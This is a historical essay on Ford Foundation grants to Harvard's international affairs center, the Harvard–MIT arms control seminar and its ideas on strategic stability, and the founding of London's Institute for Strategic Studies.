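It is unclear how much of the first round the Center for International Affairs received. Pusey said the grant was about to expire in 1965, but the China historian John Fairbank, in a letter printed as *Far Eastern Studies*, said it would support the Russian, Middle Eastern and East Asian programs for ten years and was only half used. Schelling later remarked that his center was getting "almost as much money from Ford as we did before", which would mean more than half a million dollars a year in the early 1960s. A $5.6 million grant could hardly have covered that and also supported three area programs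 for a decade. Ford probably made more than one award, and people at Harvard spoke of them as one. If so, the $5.6 million went largely or wholly to area studies.

The second round, in 1965, was much larger. The Ford Foundation listed all of these awards under International Training and Research:

| University | Award | What the money was for |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard | $12.5 million | $5.5 million for research over five years, $4.5 million for nine professorships, $2.5 million toward a building |
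| Columbia | $10.9 million | $5.9 million for research, $2.5 million for five professorships, $2.5 million toward a building |
| California, Berkeley | $5 million | Research on Communist societies and training on other foreign areas |
| California, Los Angeles | $2 million | Comparative studies of the arts, languages and the problems of poorer countries |

Together the grants came to $30.4 million, or 58 percent of what the program granted that year. Harvard's was the largest single gift in the university's history. Cotton reported in *Ford Gives University $12.5 Million For Study of International Affairs* that four of the nine chairs were for the law school and one was for the education faculty. The Faculty of Arts and Sciences was to share the other four with the school of public administration.

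The new terms were supposed to stop individual centers from dealing with Ford separately. Pusey would chair a university-wide committee to review Harvard's international research and distribute the $5.5 million. The Crimson's editors feared that the committee would again reward size and influence. They wanted it to favor research on non-Western countries, because federal agencies and RAND already supported work on nuclear weapons and alliance strategy. They also thought that much recent research on Western strategy had become sterile.

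Fairbank answered that the editors were too late. He wrote that Harvard had spent years planning for this money and had already allocated it, and that the bread line had "operated long ago". He added that scholars of non-Western countries could take heart because Chairman Mao was basically on their side. He was joking, but trouble in Asia did help to raise funds for studying it.

Two years later the committee had done little except divide the money fairly. It had not reviewed the programs, and Schelling praised it for resisting the temptation to use the budget to push its own ideas. It may have done so little partly because its members included Bowie, whose center was among the largest claimants. In Schelling's view the grant simply kept existing programs going for five more years. The change in terms gave the centers some financial security until 1970, but it does not seem to have changed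 what they studied.

### How much of it was for security?

None of the published purposes of the 1965 awards mentions war, weapons or arms control. But a research grant to a center that employed Schelling and Kissinger must have paid for some work on those subjects, and a rough estimate is possible for Harvard.

Of the $12.5 million, $7 million went to the building and the chairs, leaving $5.5 million for research, or $1.1 million a year. The Center for International Affairs received $515,000 of this in 1965–66, and the next year it spent 63 percent of its research budget on development. If the center divided Ford's money in the same proportions, about $190,000 a year went to its other subjects, which included European politics and diplomacy as well as military force. Over five years that comes to a little under $1 million, about 8 percent of the grant, and security research received only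 part of that sum.

A more generous calculation gives a similar answer. The center had $284,000 for research on subjects other than development in 1966–67. If Ford paid for all of this, all of it was security research, and the amount was the same every year, the total would be $1.4 million, or 11 percent of the grant. But the government was paying for some of the arms control work, so the true figure is probably well below that.

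These sums leave out the chairs and the building. The first people named to the chairs included the sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset, the economist Richard Musgrave and the law professor Jerome Cohen, none of whom mainly studied military affairs. The building was meant to house the Center for International Affairs as well as the centers for Russian, Middle Eastern and East Asian studies.

Even a rough estimate is impossible for Columbia and Berkeley. Milbauer, in *Columbia Obtains Slightly Smaller Grant from Ford*, mentions programs in international relations, education, law and journalism, and institutes for Western Europe and Latin America. Some of the $5.9 million for research may also have reached Columbia's Institute of War and Peace Studies, which had existed since 1951, but the announced terms do not specify this. Columbia used some of the earlier $5.5 million for a new research program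 on Communist affairs, according to a news report reproduced by LittleSis, a database about powerful people and institutions. Part of Berkeley's money was for the same subject.

Whether that counts as security research depends on the definition. An expert on Soviet politics may be more useful to a defense planner than another theorist of deterrence, and on Richard Bissell's view of the Communist threat, much of the development work would count too. But security studies in the narrower sense received at most about a tenth of Harvard's 1965 grant and an unknown, probably small, part of the others. Citing the $30.4 million as Ford's investment in security studies overstates it many times over.

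A small share could still matter a good deal. Jones thought that without the center, Harvard would probably not have had Schelling to teach games and strategy or Samuel Huntington to teach political change. A theorist like Schelling needed little more than a salary, time and good colleagues. But according to the Belfer Center, the biochemist Paul Doty found no university courses on arms control and international security in the early 1970s, so he started a separate program at Harvard in 1973. The earlier grants had supported some excellent researchers in the field but had not made it a regular part of what students could study.

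### The attack on the center, 1969–1970

Opponents of the Vietnam War saw the center as part of the government that was fighting it. On September 25, 1969, a group broke in around noon, painted slogans on the walls, beat someone up and threw rocks through the windows of the secretaries' offices. Students for a Democratic Society (SDS), the main radical student organization, denied involvement and blamed a splinter group in a letter to the Crimson, *SDS Not Involved* (1969). In October another group, the November Action Committee, announced a "tour" of the building to explain why it should close. The center's program director, Joseph Nye, said he would be delighted to meet the visitors and had nothing to hide. A committee spokesman told Magalif, in *Radicals to Be Welcomed at CFIA*, that the group was not interested in hearing what the staff were doing.

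A year later, on October 14, 1970, a bomb went off on the third floor shortly after one in the morning. It wrecked three offices and badly damaged the library. According to The Harvard Crimson's *CFIA Bombed*, an anonymous caller had warned the police 24 minutes earlier to get the janitor out.

SDS set out its case most fully in a letter that November, *Several Points* (1970). Its weakest charge was that the center had CIA money. SDS cited two facts, neither of which shows that the agency paid for anything at Harvard. Another organization, which received money from foundations linked to the CIA, co-signed the contracts of the center's overseas advisers. The center also held seminars with its counterpart at MIT, which by then had given up its CIA contracts.

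The charges about the Development Advisory Service were stronger. Bowie had said that the center did not concentrate on Southeast Asia, and had pointed out that it published little on the region. SDS replied that 32 percent of the service's budget went there. These claims could both be true, since Bowie was counting publications and SDS was measuring spending. The service was advising the government of Indonesia, where the army had taken power amid the killing of, by SDS's figure, 500,000 Communists and their supporters. Bowie defended this work by saying that anyone who tried to judge a government's politics would "never work for anyone", because there were so few democracies. The center described itself as open, but SDS also complained that the service had kept its annual reports confidential until 1966 and still would not release its interim reports.

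The students also listed the careers of the professors who oversaw the service. Most had held government posts, and two, Milton Katz and Don Price, had been senior officials of the Ford Foundation. These careers are better evidence of how well people at Harvard and Ford knew each other than of the imperialism SDS thought they proved. Bundy, who had hired Bowie, was now Ford's president. McCloy, whom Bowie had served in Germany, had chaired Ford's trustees when they made the $12.5 million grant.

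The center's members replied that it was a forum for scholars and took no positions. In *CFIA Clarification*, a letter to the Crimson during the invasion of Cambodia in 1970, they wrote that the center did no classified research and published its results, and that members who advised the government did so as individuals. Most of the signers wanted to end American involvement in Vietnam. The political scientist Stanley Hoffmann, a critic of the government who had never taken its money, defended the center on grounds of academic freedom in *Hoffmann Criticizes NAC Tour* (1969), but he also saw "an urgent need" to reexamine the responsibility of social scientists and to revise universities' relations with public policy. Bowie refused to debate SDS publicly; by then, the group was calling for the center's abolition.

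The distinction between the center and its members was correct under university rules, but it did not settle much. In a critical history of the center, The Harvard Crimson reported that Schelling credited its arms control work with real influence. He said that its associates had reached key people under Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and helped to delay a missile defense system, and that the center's prodding had led to the American proposal for the hotline to Moscow. If he was right, its members could not easily present the center as only a place where scholars happened to meet. Some of its arms control research was also less neutral than the name suggests. In a 1965 study for the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, Halperin judged arms control by whether it helped the United States and its allies, and he doubted that agreements to restrain insurgency would serve Western interests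 if the West could wage guerrilla warfare successfully itself.

SDS also published part of a 1967 letter that protesters had taken from a university building. Benjamin Brown, who ran the Fellows program, had written to a Harvard dean about a planned series of meetings on international security. Brown wrote that the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency thought the project important and would probably make a substantial contribution, but that "for reasons you will understand" the center would prefer private financing. The published passage does not give the reasons. He may have wanted foreign guests to trust the meetings, or to avoid another government contract a year after the newspapers had exposed the CIA's dealings with MIT. If a foundation had paid for the meetings, its grant list would not have shown the agency's interest.

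## The Harvard–MIT arms control circle

The arms control seminar that Harvard's center ran with MIT grew out of a circle of physicists, economists and lawyers who had been meeting around Boston since the late 1950s. Between the spring of 1960 and early 1961, this circle produced a special journal issue, a summer study, the seminar and a short book. Many ideas that later arms control scholars worked with come from those months. Harvard's own account lists Ford among the supporters, but most of the firm evidence about funding points to other patrons.

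### From discussion groups to a handbook

In his dissertation on American arms control experts, *Insiders and outsiders* (2014), Benjamin Wilson traces the field to local disarmament advocates who mixed with theorists of nuclear deterrence. The two groups did not start with a common doctrine.

Members of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a learned society based near Boston, did much of the organizing. In July 1957 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, for the first Pugwash conference. According to Boyd (2022), in *From the Archives*, the scientists Eugene Rabinowitch and Leo Szilard urged the Academy the next year to take up this kind of work. Paul Doty and other members did so, overseeing a project on the technical problems of arms limitation that ran from 1958 to 1962.

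Other people were looking for private money. In an oral history from Columbia University (2006), the philanthropist Mary Lasker recalled that the magazine editor Norman Cousins and a man named Leghorn visited her just after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957. They asked her to support a committee of the National Planning Association, a private research group, on how to achieve arms control in stages. The association published a committee report, *1970 Without Arms Control*, in May 1958.

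Jerome Wiesner, an MIT engineer who sat on President Eisenhower's science advisory committee, wrote that discussion groups had met around Boston for two years, badly handicapped by the lack of published work on arms control. He attributed the lack to the fact that hardly anyone had worked on the subject. He did not blame secrecy, since plenty of secret military information reached the technical journals and newspaper columns.

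Wiesner was introducing *Arms Control* (1960), a special issue of the Academy's journal *Daedalus* meant to fill the gap. Gerald Holton, the editor of *Daedalus*, had decided late in 1959 that there was finally enough good work for one. Wiesner chaired the guest board, which included Robert Bowie and Henry Kissinger of Harvard's center. The mathematician Donald Brennan served as guest editor. On May 20 and 21, 1960, most of the authors met privately with about forty other specialists to discuss the drafts. Albert Wohlstetter and Henry Rowen, who had both worked on RAND's studies of bomber bases, took part. The argument continued by mail, and several authors substantially rewrote their papers.

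The issue contained 20 essays in about 400 pages. Edward Teller, a leading advocate of the hydrogen bomb, wrote about whether arms control was feasible, and the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm argued for unilateral disarmament. The contributors' opinions varied widely, but nearly all of them had worked closely with the government in the previous decade. Holton had chosen authors who would represent American views, because any treaty would need the support of the government's advisers and the Senate. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' page on the book version, *Arms Control, Disarmament and National Security*, President Kennedy called the issue the "Bible" on the subject.

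The summer study took place between the May conference and the seminar's first meetings. It was part of the Academy's arms limitation project, which met that summer and fall at Endicott House, an MIT estate near Boston, though later writers often call it a Harvard–MIT study. In *Endless Summer* (Arms Control Wonk, 2012), the arms control analyst Michael Krepon lists the physicists Hans Bethe and Victor Weisskopf among the participants, along with Schelling, Morton Halperin, Rowen and Wiesner. The Academy printed their working papers in a cheap volume of seminar notes, rough calculations and short essays. In one of them, the lawyer Roger Fisher argued that a country could create a rule by behaving consistently, even if nobody wrote it down.

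Some participants were still planning for disarmament. The physicist David Frisch and the lawyer Louis Sohn drafted a proposal for disarmament in stages. According to a newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, they presented it to a meeting of scientists from East and West. The study also produced two books: the Twentieth Century Fund's *Arms reduction* (1961), a 162-page collection, and Schelling and Halperin's *Strategy and arms control* (1961), which became far better known.

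### Monday nights

The Harvard–MIT Joint Seminar on Arms Control met in its original form from the fall of 1960 until 1972. The best description of how it worked is in a letter from Schelling (1966) to John Foster, the Pentagon's director of research and engineering. The members met on alternate Monday nights during the academic year. Most were professors at the two universities, joined by a few visiting researchers and a very few people from Boston-area companies. The discussions were off the record, but a junior faculty member usually took minutes, which went only to the members.

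Schelling guessed that about half the members were consultants or advisers to some part of the defense establishment. This made them well informed, and the privacy presumably let them speak more freely than they could in print. The privacy also meant that outsiders could not easily find out which arguments had failed, or whether anyone had argued hard against the government's policies.

In the seminar's first months, Schelling and Halperin brought in chapters of their book as they wrote them to get the other members' reactions. *Chapter III -- Harvard, Havana and Nukes* (2010), a blog chapter about the law professor John McNaughton, names McGeorge Bundy, Walt Rostow, Kissinger, Wiesner, Doty and the lawyer Abram Chayes among those members. McNaughton joined that fall because Schelling encouraged him to.

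The subject widened over the years to include military strategy in general and the problems of alliances. Schelling's letter was about a session on chemical and biological weapons that the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson was organizing for February 28, 1966. Schelling wanted the Pentagon to let the scientific director of Fort Detrick, the Army's biological weapons laboratory, join the discussion, a request few academic seminars could have made with much hope of success.

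Hardly any students were learning the subject when the seminar started. According to Collier's *Harvard. Course Outline and Readings for Economics and National Security. Schelling, 1960*, only two graduate students registered for Schelling's course that spring, though 14 did the following year. His reading list was heavy on RAND papers, cost analysis, game theory (the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose) and mathematical models of combat. The seminar introduced this way of thinking to lawyers, physicists and historians who were already in a position to use it.

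### Who paid

The money behind these activities is documented unevenly:

| Activity | What the record shows | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Boston discussions, late 1950s | The Academy oversaw one project from 1958 | The source of its money |
| Conference and *Daedalus* issue, 1960 | The Johnson Foundation of Racine, Wisconsin, paid | The amount |
| Summer study, 1960 | The Academy organized it and met at MIT's estate | The source of its money |
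| Joint seminar, from fall 1960 | The Harvard and MIT centers sponsored it | Any grant made specifically for it |
| *Strategy and Arms Control*, 1961 | The Twentieth Century Fund published it | Who paid for the authors' time |

The importance of foundation money is clear only for the *Daedalus* issue. Holton thanked the Johnson Foundation for making "this whole enterprise possible" and wrote that without its quick decision the conference and the issue might well have failed. The Johnson Foundation was small compared with Ford, and it probably got more for its money here than Ford did from many far larger grants.

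The Twentieth Century Fund, a research foundation in New York, published both books from the summer study. It may well have helped pay for the study too, since foundations that publish books have often funded the research in them, but library catalogues list it only as the publisher.

The evidence for Ford's support comes mainly from David Atkinson, the historian of Harvard's center. In *The Power of Restraint in the “Golden Age” of Arms Control*, a tribute to Schelling published in Epicenter, he writes that the "intellectual and financial resources" of Harvard, MIT and Ford supported the book. Atkinson worked in the center's papers and interviewed Schelling, so his account deserves some weight. But he gives no grant, date or amount, and he doesn't distinguish support for the summer study from support for the seminar or for Schelling's ordinary work at the center. At least one other recent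 historian has written that Ford funded the Harvard–MIT group in the early 1960s, but the source cited is the blog chapter on McNaughton, which lists the group's members and never mentions Ford.

Atkinson may mean only that Ford was supporting the center. The seminar needed little more than a room and a typist, so some of the roughly $20,000 a year that Ford gave for the center's running costs could have paid for it. By that standard, the CIA was also a patron of the seminar, because MIT's center still had CIA contracts in 1960. Nothing shows that either Ford or the CIA intended its money for the seminar.

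By 1965–66 Ford was providing about half the budget of Harvard's center, so it very likely paid for some of the seminar's Monday meetings, though the ideas that made the circle famous were already five years old. The evidence for Ford's support of Doty's committee for talks with Soviet scientists is more direct. *RG XXI-B*, an archive guide from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, records that Ford funded the committee from 1963.

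The seminar's members also included Milton Katz, the former Ford official, and Bundy, the foundation's future president. It is at least as plausible that Bundy took the seminar's ideas to Ford as that Ford introduced them to the seminar.

### What stability means

The circle's work centered on strategic stability, a condition in which neither side gains by striking first. Schelling had set out a version of the idea in a 1958 RAND paper on the fear of surprise attack. He had trained as an economist and built models of national income in which a small disturbance either fades or spreads through the economy, and he thought about fear between enemies in much the same way.

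To take invented numbers, suppose a false alarm makes Washington's leaders think a Soviet attack is 10 percentage points more likely. They put their bombers on alert, and Moscow's leaders see this and raise their estimate of an American attack by 5 points. If Washington's estimate then rises by another 2.5 points, and Moscow's by a little over 1, the alarm dies down. But if each reaction is larger than the one before, the two governments can frighten each other into a war that neither wanted. The size of the reactions depends largely on how much a country would lose by letting the other strike first.

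In a hypothetical attack between two countries with equal numbers of missiles, one fires a single missile at each of the other's. Each shot has a chance of destroying its target, called the kill chance. The expected number of survivors is the number of missiles attacked multiplied by each one's chance of surviving. With 100 missiles and a kill chance of 80 percent, that is 100 × 0.2, or 20. Because the two sides are equal, the answer is the same whichever attacks.

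| Missiles on each side | Kill chance | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% | 20 |
| 100 | 20% | 80 |
| 200 | 20% | 160 |
| 10 | 80% | 2 |

With 100 missiles on each side, lowering each missile's chance of being destroyed in an attack from 80 to 20 percent leaves four times as many to retaliate. The two countries can do this without giving up any weapons, by burying their missiles in concrete or putting them in submarines. Doubling the protected force would then double the number that survive. If the countries instead disarmed to 10 vulnerable missiles each, only two would survive on average, and there is about an 11 percent chance that none would, which might tempt a reckless government to attack in a crisis. A leader with 10 such missiles would also have a strong reason to fire them before losing them.

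In *The strategy of conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), Schelling made a related argument that, under treaties limiting missiles, concern about surprise attack could lead to "a downright reversal" of the usual answer about how low the limit should be. Suppose a country needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, and each missile fired at them has a 50 percent chance of destroying its target. To leave only 100, an enemy would have to fire 200 missiles at a force of 200, 800 at a force of 400 (two at each), and 2,400 at a force of 800 (three at each). Under a low limit, a country could therefore gain a dangerous advantage by secretly building a few extra missiles, while under a high limit it would have to hide a huge number.

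More weapons don't always make countries safer. If each side has 50 missiles and an attack has a 20 percent chance of destroying each one, an average of 40 would survive, twice as many as if each side had 100 missiles and the chance were 80 percent. Protection matters more than numbers in these examples, and two countries could make deep cuts safely if their remaining missiles were hard enough to destroy.

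RAND's bomber study had already used this kind of reasoning to estimate how much of the American force would survive a Soviet raid. Schelling's approach required making this estimate for both sides and wanting the enemy's missiles to survive too. In his essay for the *Daedalus* issue, *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (reprinted by the journal in 2005), he wrote that the two countries might even negotiate for more arms, or for different ones. He accepted that this could cost more than an arms race without agreements.

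Schelling also accepted that a missile able to destroy a city but too inaccurate to hit another missile is stabilizing, because it gives neither side a reason to strike first. He compared the result to an exchange of hostages. For the same reason, a defense that protects cities can be destabilizing. If a country could shoot down half of the 20 enemy missiles that survived its first strike, it would face only 10, as if the strike had destroyed 10 more.

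### What the arithmetic assumes

The table depends on several assumptions, some of which soon stopped being true. It assumes first that each missile can attack only one target. When the forces are equal, the attacker therefore uses all its missiles to destroy only part of the enemy's and ends up worse off. In the 1970s both superpowers deployed missiles with several warheads. An attacker with 100 missiles carrying three warheads each could use 34 of them to attack all 100 of the enemy's. With a kill chance of 80 percent, it would have 66 missiles left against about 20.

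The example also treats each missile's survival as independent of the others', but a single design flaw could make all of a country's silos weaker than expected. An attack on its leaders or communications could also leave 80 intact missiles with no one able to order their use. Nobody knew the true chance of destroying a missile either, because no country had ever tried such an attack.

Schelling worried about accidental war as well as deliberate attacks. In his essay *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, he argued that perhaps the most important protection against accidental war was a force that could survive an attack. A government that knows its missiles will survive can wait to find out whether a blip on the radar is an attack or a meteor. This is a strong argument for protecting weapons but a weaker one for having 200 rather than 100, since every extra weapon is one more that somebody can mishandle.

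Finally, people who agreed on all of the arithmetic could still support very different forces, because the table doesn't show how many survivors are enough. If the prospect of losing two large cities would deter any sane government, even the last row might be fairly safe most of the time, but if a government needs 100 survivors to feel secure, only the third row is enough.

### Wiesner's feedback and the case for disarmament

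Wiesner thought about stability as an engineer. He had been trained in control systems, which use feedback. They measure how far something has drifted from its target and correct it, as a thermostat does with room temperature. In the talk summary *Disarmament, Arms Control, and Stability*, Wilson (2014) explains that Wiesner wanted to correct the arms race in this way over the long term, through comprehensive systems of arms control. The strategic analysts preferred what Wilson calls the "static stability" of deterrence.

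Suppose two countries agree to keep 100 protected missiles each, and an attack would have a 20 percent chance of destroying each one. Ten years later, better guidance has raised that chance to 80 percent. Neither country has broken the agreement, but the expected number of surviving missiles has fallen from 80 to 20. A system of the kind Wiesner favored would keep measuring and adjusting, perhaps by restricting missile tests or moving the missiles to sea. In his foreword to *Daedalus*, he wrote that each superpower was "running an arms race with itself", because both could soon match whatever either invented. He wanted governments to begin trying carefully studied measures without first insisting on a complete blueprint.

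Wilson's contrast is useful but slightly overstated. Schelling's 1958 model also dealt with how two sides adjust to each other, and at the summer study he remarked that an arms race might level off if both sides built forces for retaliation but might have no limit if both prepared to strike first. He also knew that technology could overturn an agreement. In his *Daedalus* essay, he warned that a satellite meant to give friendly warning might a year later prove useful for choosing targets, and that even experts would disagree about whether a given measure was stabilizing.

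The two men differed more over the remedy. Wiesner hoped for comprehensive agreements, which would have required a great deal of inspection. Schelling thought arms control might be "something more informal" than the conferences at Geneva. His example was the pause in nuclear testing, which the superpowers had kept up for some time without a formal agreement, largely because each expected the other to resume if it did. He also hoped his approach might eventually win over the armed services.

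Schelling's version of arms control probably succeeded more partly because a government could protect its own missiles without Soviet permission, and because the Air Force and Navy could support a kind of arms control that gave them new missiles. Wiesner's version needed continual cooperation between enemies and suited smaller forces. In a 1986 interview in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, Wiesner agreed that he had believed in finite deterrence, the view that a limited number of weapons is enough to deter an attack.

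Advocates of disarmament objected to the whole approach. In September 1960 Harvard's student newspaper, The Harvard Crimson, printed *Unilateral Steps Toward Disarmament*, a statement by the Committees of Correspondence, a group that wanted to enlist intellectuals in ending the arms race. *Unilateral Steps* argued that negotiations would never be urgent enough until governments flatly rejected reliance on mass destruction. Its example was the talks on a nuclear test ban, where American officials worried that the Soviets might secretly test small bombs. For people committed to abolishing nuclear weapons, it said, that risk "becomes acceptable", because a ban would establish the principle of international authority over arms. Schelling approached the same ban by asking whether more testing would produce weapons better suited to retaliation or to a first strike.

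Brennan gave the circle's usual answer to unilateral disarmament in his own *Daedalus* essay. A nation that gave up all its weapons and did not resist might survive physically, he thought, but its political system probably would not survive, and its standard of living was still less likely to. This is a fair reply to people who proposed to disarm completely whatever the Soviets did. It is less effective against the Committees' statement, which called for first steps by one side and then for international agreement.

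Critics also disliked the strategists' tone. The sociologist Irving Louis Horowitz called Schelling and others like him "new civilian militarists". Schelling told Atkinson many years later that he didn't mind being called a Cold Warrior but had wanted deterrence "to work, in both directions". Wilson has since revived part of the criticism, arguing in the Harvard Gazette's *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren’t peacemakers we thought they were* (2025) that the early arms controllers ended up protecting existing interests.

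Schelling's side was right that badly designed cuts in weapons could make war more likely. But the table cannot settle the dispute, because it only covers the temptation to attack. If war came anyway, 160 surviving missiles would kill far more people than two, and someone who thought deterrence was bound to fail eventually could reasonably prefer the last row to the third.

### From Cambridge to Washington

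When Kennedy took office in January 1961, many of the seminar's members went to work for him. Bundy became national security adviser, with Rostow and later the economist Carl Kaysen as his deputies. Wiesner became the president's science adviser and Chayes the State Department's legal adviser. Rowen and McNaughton went to the Pentagon, where McNaughton became deputy for arms control under Paul Nitze in October 1961. Schelling remembered getting *Strategy and Arms Control* to the new officials within two weeks of the inauguration.

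Atkinson writes that one can rarely trace the influence of academic research on an administration "so clearly and directly". The route from the seminar to the administration is clear, but the seminar had been meeting for only a few months, and Kennedy did not choose these men because they had attended it. Bundy was already a powerful dean, Rostow and Wiesner were experienced advisers, and Rowen had been studying nuclear war at RAND since the early 1950s. The seminar probably did more to give them a common vocabulary than to shape their opinions or get them their jobs. That could still be valuable, since an official who heard "stabilizing" in a meeting would know what his former colleagues meant by it.

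The same connections also brought Kennedy ideas that had little to do with arms control. In July 1961, during the crisis over West Berlin, he read a paper by Schelling on how the United States might use nuclear weapons there. Schelling advised that any such use should aim to frighten the Soviet leaders by raising the risk of a general war, and that destroying the targets was incidental. Bundy noted that the paper had made a "deep impression" on the president. In *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, an essay on Schelling's thought, the historian Francis Gavin points out that this advice fits badly with *Strategy and Arms Control*, a book Schelling had written at about the same time with the aim of reducing the danger of war.

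Nitze pointed out the practical problem that if the United States used three weapons as a signal, the Soviets might use six, and the Americans would then use 12, until somebody decided to stop signaling and take advantage of a first strike. Schelling had warned of the same kind of escalating reaction in his own model of fear.

As an assistant secretary of defense, McNaughton helped plan the bombing of North Vietnam. Gavin traces the plan's gradual increases in force to Schelling's belief that measured violence could persuade an opponent to back down. Any assessment that counts the circle's access to power as a success for arms control should also consider its part in the bombing. Gavin also gives the circle's ideas about stability considerable credit for the 1972 agreements, in which the superpowers limited their missile defenses and some of their missiles.

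### Did the circle create the hotline?

Schelling made the most specific claim about the circle's influence, that the center's prodding led to the hotline. He told The Harvard Crimson around 1970 that Rostow and Rowen had persuaded Llewellyn Thompson, the American negotiator at Geneva, to propose the line to the Soviet delegate, who accepted.

Parts of this are plausible. Rostow and Rowen had both attended the seminar and held government posts where they could press such an idea. Schelling had thought about the problem early. According to Atkinson, Schelling's consulting work on the nuclear forces had shown him several gaps, including the lack of an instant link between the Kremlin and the White House. His theory also recommended cheap devices of this kind, which helped two enemies avoid a mistaken war.

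The details of Schelling's account are less reliable, because they do not match the formal negotiation. Thompson was the American ambassador in Moscow until the summer of 1962 and then an adviser on Soviet affairs in Washington. Charles Stelle signed the hotline agreement for the United States at Geneva on June 20, 1963. Thompson may have raised the matter with Soviet officials in some other setting, and Schelling may have confused the two.

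The idea also came from outside the circle. In March 1960, before the seminar existed, Jess Gorkin, the editor of the Sunday magazine *Parade*, published an open letter urging Eisenhower and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev to set up a direct line. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive. After that, both governments could see without academic advice why faster communication would be useful. In December 1962 the American delegation at Geneva submitted a paper on reducing the risk of accidental war, and its proposals included better emergency communications.

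The circle probably helped make the hotline a respectable proposal inside the government before the crisis made it urgent. A stronger claim would require letters or memoranda from Rostow, Rowen or Thompson, because Schelling was describing his own colleagues' achievements several years after the event.

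## The Institute for Strategic Studies in London

Ford's role in the Harvard–MIT circle is hard to document, but the foundation certainly paid to set up the Institute for Strategic Studies in London. The founders announced the institute in November 1958, with a council of British churchmen, retired officers, journalists, academics and politicians. The Guardian's headline was "Institute for Defence Study, British Members, U.S. Finance".

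### Why the British wanted an institute

In the 1940s most British people who thought about nuclear weapons at all regarded them as an American matter. Michael Howard, a military historian and one of the institute's founders, explained this change in a 2017 interview, Allin and Howard's *A Historical Sensibility*. Britain acquired its own atomic bomb in the early 1950s, and the hydrogen bomb followed. People could still think of the first atomic bombs as larger versions of ordinary ones, since conventional raids had done more damage to Tokyo than the atomic bomb had done to Hiroshima, but nobody could think of hydrogen bombs that way. The United States was also threatening massive retaliation, and it was unclear what Britain's few bombs would add.

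Three overlapping groups took up the problem. The first group met at Chatham House, a London institute for the study of international affairs, and included the Labour politician Denis Healey, the journalist Richard Goold-Adams and Rear-Admiral Sir Anthony Buzzard, a former head of naval intelligence. The second consisted of churchmen led by Bishop George Bell of Chichester, who had been troubled by the bombing of cities during the Second World War. Howard belonged to the third, a dining club of military correspondents and retired officers that the strategist Basil Liddell Hart had brought together.

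Healey feared that Western Europe was losing its will to defend itself. According to Powerbase's critical profile, *International Institute for Strategic Studies*, the Chatham House group formed after Healey warned in a July 1955 magazine article that apathy about defense bred neutralism. The churchmen were more concerned with the moral implications of nuclear war. Both concerns led to the question of whether governments could keep a nuclear war limited, the subject of a pamphlet by the Chatham House group.

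In January 1957 they held a joint conference in Brighton. Howard chaired a junior group that had to consider what to do next. It proposed a permanent organization to continue the discussion, and the conference agreed. The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament began at about the same time, and Howard saw the two organizations as different social groups' responses to the same danger.

### A request for £1,000

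The new organization had almost no money until Healey met Shepard Stone, who ran Ford's International Affairs program, at a private conference of European and American leaders in Italy in October 1957. According to Healey's memoirs, as reported by Powerbase, he asked for £1,000 to keep distributing American articles to his associates, and Stone replied that Ford gave nothing under $100,000. Howard remembered the minimum as $20,000. Healey drafted an application, and Ford granted $150,000 for three years. The amount comes from The Times's report on the launch, not from Ford's accounts. The institute's press release, excerpted in SourceWatch's *International Institute for Strategic Studies*, confirms that Ford financed the first three years.

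Healey had asked for £1,000, or $2,800 at the exchange rate of the time, and Ford gave more than fifty times that. The Brighton conference had called for a permanent organization nine months earlier, so the idea did not originate with Ford. But Stone's refusal to make a small grant helped turn a mailing list into an institute with a director, an office and a journal.

### Buchan's institute

The first director was Alastair Buchan, the defense correspondent of The Observer, who had also worked in Washington and knew many of the Americans in the field. He had a tiny staff, dingy offices off the Strand, and broader ambitions for the institute than some of its founders. According to Howard and Rhode, in *IISS First Thirty Years*, Buchan wanted it to study the whole relationship between defense and foreign policy, and would not confine it to "Buzzardry", his name for Admiral Buzzard's interest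 in limiting nuclear war.

The first annual conference, at Oxford in 1959, was about independence within NATO. Buchan turned its discussions into a book, *NATO in the 1960s* (1960), about how well American nuclear weapons could protect Western Europe and whether Western Europeans should have their own. Howard told Allin that several American guests had not been on speaking terms with one another before they came.

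The institute also started a journal, *Survival*, which at first reprinted articles on nuclear weapons. Healey had originally wanted £1,000 for something similar. In 1961 the institute launched a series of studies, the Adelphi Papers. The IISS, as the institute is now called, dates the series from Buchan's "The Evolution of NATO". A year later the institute published *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* by Leonard Beaton and John Maddox, which Powerbase calls the first serious book-length study of the subject.

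The institute published the first issue of its annual count of Soviet and NATO forces, which became *The Military Balance*, in late 1959. The Times noted that the issue gave no sources, and the newspaper doubted its figure of 175 effective Soviet divisions. NATO had long used that number to press its members for more troops, but a division on paper may be far below full strength. A CIA man who had joined the institute told Buchan privately that the issue was "replete with errors". After that, Buchan checked each publication with the British government, and Howard wrote in his memoirs of "shadowy figures" who supplied information.

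The count was still useful, because a journalist or member of parliament could now look up figures that had previously been scattered or secret. But the institute depended more on the British government than on Ford for its facts, and readers could not tell which numbers came from published sources and which came from officials with an interest in how large the Soviet army looked.

### Hedley Bull's argument

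In 1959 the institute recruited Hedley Bull, a young Australian at the London School of Economics who had just spent two years, funded by the Rockefeller Foundation, visiting the main American centers of arms control work. It set up a study group to help him write *The Control of the Arms Race* (1961). *Hedley Bull* (Krepon 2012) lists members including Buchan, Buzzard, Thomas Schelling, Albert Wohlstetter and Philip Noel-Baker, a Labour politician who had campaigned for disarmament for decades.

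Bull defined arms control as "restraint internationally exercised upon armaments policy". The restraint could apply to the number, type, deployment or use of a state's weapons. The hotline fits this definition awkwardly because it was a telegraph link and did not limit any state's weapons.

Bull argued that arms races generally arise from political conflicts, continue because of them and subside with them. He therefore thought it a mistake to try to end a conflict by abolishing the weapons. But he also thought that certain kinds, numbers and deployments of weapons could make a decision to go to war more likely, which is the concern behind strategic stability. He considered arms control worth trying for that reason, but believed that states would adopt it and keep to it only under certain political conditions, and that no agreement could settle what they would want later.

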